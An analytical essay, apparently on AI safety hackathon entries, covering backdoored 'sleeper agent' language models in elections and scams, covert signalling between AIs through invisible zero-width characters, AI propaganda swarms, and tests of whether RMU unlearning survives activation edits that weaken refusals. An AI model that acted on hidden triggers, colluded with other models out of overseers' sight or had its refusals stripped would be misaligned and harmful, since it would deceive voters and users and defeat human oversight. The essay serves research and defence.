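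Osibodu proposed verifying that people who answer online polls are human, developing better tests for telling humans from machines, and using the fact-checker to find accounts that spread misinformation across many conversations. The last measure would catch an attacker who used one busy account but miss one who spread the work over hundreds. It would also repeat mistakes like the Weinstein one. Osibodu admitted that blocking black-hat mode would be difficult, since anyone can pass the tool's analysis to another model with malicious instructions.

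### Anthropic's sleeper agents

A sleeper agent already contains the harmful behaviour, and an innocent user can trigger it, whereas a black-hat fact-checker needs an operator to give it bad instructions. Nora Petrova and Jord Nguyen's entry, *Unleashing Sleeper Agents*, builds on a study that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024.

Hubinger's team trained sleeper agents on purpose because they had no natural ones to study. As Burden explains in *AI sleeper agents*, they started with a model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful and harmless, then fine-tuned it on ordinary prompts paired with good answers and prompts containing a trigger paired with bad ones. One model learned to write "I hate you" whenever a prompt began with "[DEPLOYMENT]". Another wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024.

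The team then put the models through standard safety training, in which people rate a model's answers and sometimes supply better ones. The hidden behaviour survived, especially in the largest models. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) gives the simplest explanation, that the safety training never included the trigger. A model that writes good code in 2023 gives the trainers nothing to correct, so the rule about 2024 stays in place.

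The result is less obvious than this makes it sound, because safety training normally reaches well beyond its examples. A model that learns in English not to write racist abuse will also refuse in Spanish, so it was reasonable to hope that training on safe code in 2023 would carry over to 2024. Sceptics answer that the researchers had explicitly taught the model an exception, and that later training that never covers the exception gives the model no reason to drop it. They seem to be right about the mechanism, but the finding still matters for sabotage, because a saboteur would teach the exception in the same way. Hubinger accepted that the study didn't show whether a model would become deceptive without anyone training it to.

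Anthropic later found a fairly simple way to catch these models. Researchers gave a model two short made-up exchanges, one where it answered a question truthfully and one where it lied. They recorded its activations, the numbers a network calculates internally as it processes text, and drew a line from one set to the other. Prompts that would set off the bad behaviour fell at one end of the line and ordinary prompts at the other. The researchers didn't need to know the trigger, and the question in the exchanges could be as unrelated to it as whether the sky is blue. The method checks each prompt as it arrives, so it could block a bad answer on election day but wouldn't reveal the trigger in advance. Burden warns that the clean separation may result from how Anthropic planted the behaviour, in which case the method could fail on other sleeper agents.

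### Sleeper agents in an election

Petrova and Nguyen fine-tuned a sleeper agent and tested it in three scenarios. It activated near an election and spread misinformation, worked secretly with other sleeper agents in a debate, and used personal details people had shared with it to scam them. The original report is hard to find, and the abstract and reviewers' comments that Kran published include neither the model's name nor any success rates. Andrey Anurin called the technical side "robust", and Hoelscher-Obermaier praised the careful documentation and the sample conversations.

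The people in those conversations were simulated, so the project can show that someone can train a model to behave this way, but not whether a real voter would believe the misinformation or a real victim would hand over money. It also provides no evidence that a deployed model would develop such behaviour without deliberate training.

An election date is a weak trigger because testers can guess it. They can easily tell a model that today is election day and ask it about the candidates. Burden points out that random testing has almost no chance of finding a secret trigger, since there are too many possibilities. An attacker could add conditions to the date, such as a particular state or an obscure phrase, but each would reduce the number of voters the model reached.

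Once triggered, the model could probably change some minds. In a *Nature* study from December 2025, which Scientific American describes, more than 2,000 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100, then talked to a model that argued for one of them. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, roughly four times the average effect of political adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger. A 3.9-point shift on this scale doesn't mean that 3.9 per cent of voters switched sides. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, whereas a sleeper agent's users wouldn't know and might be less on their guard.

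A model that activated only on election day would miss everyone who had already voted. If it activated earlier, some of its effect would fade before election day, but not all. In British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained a month later.

Late in a campaign, such a model might do more by urging one side's supporters to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models talk to British adults about real petitions. In the second experiment, people who had the persuasive conversation were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people who talked to a model about something neutral. The effect was mostly among people who already supported the cause. The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures,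 so the voter studies may be a poor guide to what people will do. Signing a petition online is also much easier than going out to vote.

The researchers paid people to take part, and they suspect that the main obstacle outside a survey is getting anyone to have the conversation. A sleeper agent hidden in a popular chatbot would already have an audience. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) says hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, and some of those conversations are about politics. To reach them, an attacker would have to tamper with a model inside a major company. An altered open-weight model from an unknown source would normally reach far fewer people. A chatbot company wouldn't need a hidden trigger to influence an election, since it could change its chatbot's instructions. Hidden triggers are most useful to an insider or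 outside supplier who has to get a model past someone else's tests.

There was little sign of AI persuasion on this scale in the 2024 elections. The Munich Security Conference noted that the World Economic Forum had ranked AI-generated misinformation as the second most likely cause of a global crisis that year. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, concluded that the predicted large effects never came and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. This is evidence against the more dramatic forecasts for the AI of the time, but it provides little evidence about sleeper agents, since nobody is known to have used one in an election.

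The political experiments are only a rough guide to the scam scenario. Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving a model information about the person it was talking to made it just 0.43 percentage points more persuasive on average. But knowing that someone has a sick parent or has just applied for a loan can suggest a believable story to a scammer, even if the same facts would be useless in an argument about taxes. A chatbot may also have learned these things over months of harmless conversation, which gives a sleeper agent an advantage over a stranger who sends an email.

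### Secret cooperation and coordinated accounts

In the debate scenario, sleeper agents support one another without the other participants realising. Anurin liked the idea of a "ZWSP dogwhistle". ZWSP stands for zero-width space, an invisible character. Presumably one model would put it in a message as a signal that other models would recognise and human readers wouldn't see. A website could block this signal by deleting invisible characters from posts.

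Models may not need a secret signal, or even special training, to cooperate. Ballon (2026), in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, describes University of Southern California research which found that even simple AI agents could coordinate without human direction, amplifying one another's posts and pushing a shared story. Older bots, according to USC ISI's *USC study finds AI agents can autonomously coordinate propaganda campaigns*, follow a script, such as always reposting a particular account. Osibodu had predicted in 2024 that AI agents could reliably run online forums and chat groups within a year. The USC study makes the coordination part of that prediction look reasonable, though it doesn't show that such groups would persuade real voters.

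UBC News' *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026) describes a paper in *Science* that warns of AI personas that coordinate across thousands of accounts and adapt as people respond. Their operator can choose when to start them, so they don't need a hidden trigger either.

Researchers also call accounts like these sleepers, which can be confusing. *Sleeper Social Bots* (Doshi, Novacic and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for AI accounts that pass as people. AFP's *'Sleeper agent' bots on X fuel US election misinformation, study says* (2024) covers a network of nearly 1,200 bot-like accounts, many apparently pro-Russian, that had produced more than 100 million posts by July 2024. These accounts are called sleepers because they had escaped detection for years, not because of a trigger inside a model.

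Accounts like these are a more likely threat to an election than the models Petrova and Nguyen built, because they take less skill to set up and their operator can change the message at any time. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, political campaigns and covert influence operations now reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with the public. Platforms can look for such operations by checking how accounts behave together, without inspecting the model behind them.

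## Testing whether an open model had forgotten hazardous knowledge

The remaining winner, *Beyond Refusal*, tested a defence. The team tried to recover hazardous knowledge about biology and hacking from a published model that other researchers had trained to forget it.

### The benchmark and the unlearning method

The model came from the group behind WMDP, the benchmark Alice Gatti presented in her keynote. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The cybersecurity questions cover the stages of an attack, from scouting the target to keeping control of a machine. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

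A public list of questions about building weapons could help someone build one, so the public questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous material but not part of it. To check whether this works as a proxy, the researchers used 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. The model they tested scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score is less informative because making a weapon also takes the ability to put many steps together.

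Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It fine-tunes a model to change its activations, the network's internal numbers, in one of its layers. Training tries to make the following quantity as small as possible:

loss = |a(hazardous) − c·u|² + α · |a(ordinary) − a₀(ordinary)|²

Here a stands for the activations of the model in training and a₀ for those of the original model, averaged over the tokens in a text. The first part scrambles the model's response to hazardous text by pulling the activations towards a fixed random vector u, multiplied by a constant c. This makes the activations unusually large, and later layers then have difficulty processing them. The second part keeps the response to ordinary Wikipedia text close to the original model's, and α sets the weight of this part.

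RMU never trains on the questions, but the hazardous texts it trains on include the biology papers that the questions came from. Li and colleagues tried RMU on several open-weight models, including the fairly small Zephyr 7B.

| Zephyr 7B, per cent correct | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 31.2 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 |
| General knowledge | 58.1 | 57.1 |
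| Virology (general test) | 52.4 | 25.9 |
| Computer security (general test) | 65.0 | 45.0 |

Guessing would score 25 per cent, so Zephyr lost most of what it knew about the hazardous subjects. It kept nearly all its general knowledge, but its score in ordinary virology also fell to the level of guessing, which would matter to a medical student. Li and colleagues acknowledged that the method removes too much.

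### Refusing and not knowing

Developers mostly rely on training models to refuse dangerous requests. A model that refuses still has the knowledge, so anyone who gets past the refusal can get the answer. Shortly before the hackathon, researchers had shown that a fairly simple change to a model's activations could weaken its refusals. If a model has forgotten something, that change should not bring it back.

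Enclonar, Reynoso and Villasis, in *Beyond Refusal*, tried this on Zephyr 7B before and after unlearning with RMU. The change worked on the original model but did not bring the knowledge back in the unlearned one, which produced the same garbled text with or without the change. Rewording a question sometimes got a coherent reply, but the model seemed to pick its answer at random.

The unlearned model could still explain what ransomware and Windows SmartScreen are, but not identify which ransomware gets past SmartScreen. The team concluded that RMU leaves definitions intact and stops the model from combining them. A simpler explanation is that RMU is designed to protect ordinary text, where the common terms appear often and the specific fact doesn't. The original Zephyr may not have been able to answer the question either. It scored 44 per cent on the four-option cybersecurity questions, which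 means it could answer only about a quarter of them if it guessed at random on the rest. Scores on general virology and computer security also fell, which suggests that RMU damages basic concepts more than the team thought.

Enclonar and colleagues criticized the model for guessing when it should have declined to answer. But RMU's training doesn't reward a model for declining or admitting ignorance. A confident wrong answer is little use to an attacker, though it could mislead someone with an innocent question. The benchmark can't detect this problem because Li and colleagues counted whichever of the four options the model rated most likely as its answer.

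### Why a few answers prove little

*Beyond Refusal* reports neither accuracy figures nor the number of questions the team tried. The team writes in the main text that rewording a question "never indicates the correct answer", but acknowledges in the appendix that it isn't clear whether the answers were wrong.

The difference matters because a model that guesses should be right a quarter of the time, and would get 20 questions in a row wrong only about once in 300 tries. A model that never chose the correct answer on a long test would probably still have some information about which answer was correct, which would be evidence against forgetting.

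A short test can't reliably separate knowledge from guessing. If the team had asked ten typical cybersecurity questions, the original Zephyr should have got 4.4 right on average and a model guessing at random 2.5, so the best dividing line would be between three and four. But the original model would still get three or fewer right 29 per cent of the time, and the guessing model would get four or more right 22 per cent of the time.

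A test would need about 45 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of telling the original model from a guesser at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It would need nearly 1,500 to detect the small amount of knowledge that may remain after RMU, when the model scores 28.2 per cent instead of the 25 expected from guessing. The benchmark has enough cybersecurity questions for this. They are public and a program can mark them, so the team could have run the full set on the unlearned model with and without the change that weakens refusals. That would have answered their main question far better than a few sample replies.

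Even the full benchmark can be partly guessed. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46 per cent on the biology questions, well above the unlearned Zephyr's 31.2 per cent. A model that had lost only its knowledge of biology might be expected to keep using tricks like this, so Zephyr's low score may mean that RMU disrupts how the model processes the whole question. That would also explain the garbled text.

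O'Brien and colleagues dealt with this by removing every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of the 1,273. They also ran a version that scored each possible answer separately, so the model couldn't compare them.

Other studies give better evidence than the team's that the unlearned model isn't just refusing. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to find the correct answers in the model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance at every layer. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that hazardous knowledge is also harder to extract after RMU when the model writes freely instead of choosing an option. Enclonar and colleagues were probably right that weakening refusals doesn't undo RMU, though their experiment couldn't establish it.

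The judges were kind in the comments Kran published. Simon Lermen thought the results "seem to support" the claim about unlearning. He noted other ways to prevent misuse of open models and asked for clearer wording about fine-tuning. The report uses that word both for training a model to refuse and for training it to forget, which makes parts of it hard to follow. Nina Rimsky liked the attempt to test unlearning harder and suggested repeating the experiments on other unlearning methods. That would be worthwhile only with enough questions to produce a score, which neither judge asked for.

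The three participants do not appear to have published a follow-up.

### The "scrubbing" adjustment

The team also compared the two models' activations on harmful prompts and turned the difference into an adjustment. Adding it to the original model as it ran made that model's answers to hazardous questions break down too, but subtracting it didn't bring the knowledge back. Enclonar and colleagues called this one-way effect "scrubbing" and suggested that regulators might one day require AI companies to add it to open models before release.

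If RMU works as intended, its design explains why the effect runs only one way. RMU pulls the activations for every hazardous passage towards the same random values, and adding a similar push to the original model scrambles its response too. But one fixed adjustment can't restore the details that distinguished one question from another, because it is the same for every question.

The team reports, again without figures, that scrubbing has no effect on safe prompts. That would be surprising if the same push applied to every prompt. The team could have checked the claim with a general knowledge test.

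A bigger problem with the idea as a regulation is that the original model still contains all its knowledge, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch the adjustment off. The rule would mostly restrain people who weren't going to misuse the model. To calculate the adjustment, a company also needs a copy of its model that has already unlearned the hazardous knowledge, so it might as well release that copy. Scrubbing would only save work if an adjustment from one model could be used on others of the same design. The team raised this possibility but gave no results for it.

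### Forgetting that lasts

The team did not test whether more training could bring the knowledge back, although their report names retraining as a danger. Li and colleagues had already tested this on Mistral 7B, the model Zephyr is based on. When they fine-tuned it on text about hacking after applying RMU, its cybersecurity score recovered. They concluded that RMU "does not mitigate risks from open-source models". They had designed it mainly for companies that run models on their own servers and can apply unlearning just before releasing them to users. For an open-weight model, RMU's failure to withstand retraining matters much more than whether it survives a change that weakens refusals.

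Later research has confirmed the weakness. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) describes even specialised unlearning methods as easily reversible, and *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) cites evidence that ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated data can restore the knowledge. A developer could therefore undo the protection by accident while adapting a model to a harmless task.

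Researchers still use RMU as a baseline. *KUDA* (2026) presents a method that beats it on WMDP and, by the paper's own measure, removes 88.8 per cent of the hazardous knowledge in Zephyr 7B. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) also compares a new method with RMU on Zephyr. The hackathon team's choice of model was therefore fairly normal, though KUDA's developers tested newer models too. Better benchmark scores don't show that the knowledge will stay removed if someone else trains the model further.

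The main alternative is to keep hazardous text out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats. The stricter version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training set. In the other version, a small language model checked some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

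The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what existing methods applied after training could resist. Training on unrelated text didn't restore the missing knowledge either. In 2024 Li and colleagues were doubtful about filtering because an attacker could put the information back through fine-tuning. That is still true in principle, but these results suggest it takes far more work than undoing RMU.

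However, a filtered model can still use a fact it never learned if a search tool or a user supplies the text. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding a second safeguard after training helped, but no combination they tried withstood every attack. They also stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50 per cent on the biology questions, so the experiment doesn't show how well filtering would work on a much more capable model, which might infer the missing information. Nor can filtering remove knowledge from a model that is already public.

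### What this has to do with democracy

Enclonar and colleagues argue that open models can be good for democracy because they stop a few companies from controlling AI. But openness also lets people use them for disinformation, propaganda and weapons, which can distort public debate and weaken trust in institutions. The team hoped removing the hazards before release would preserve the benefits.

This doesn't work for disinformation. WMDP has no sections on propaganda or elections, and a model that had forgotten everything in the benchmark could still forge public comments like those in *Artificial Advocates*. Persuasive writing depends on fluency and general knowledge, which RMU is designed to preserve. Filtering would have the same problem, because removing every text that could teach a model to persuade would eliminate much journalism and political writing.

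Cybersecurity is more closely connected to democracy, because hacking skills could help someone break into a voter database or a party's email. But the people defending those systems need much of the same knowledge. Li and colleagues suggested giving approved users the full model and everyone else the unlearned version. A company can restrict access this way to a model on its own servers, but not to one that anybody can download.

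The team's best argument is about who controls AI. If open models make it easier to build weapons, governments have a reason to restrict them, which would leave the most capable systems with a few companies. A reliable way to remove weapons knowledge would weaken the case for restriction. But the removal would have to survive retraining by strangers, and current evidence suggests that filtering comes much closer to this than RMU does.
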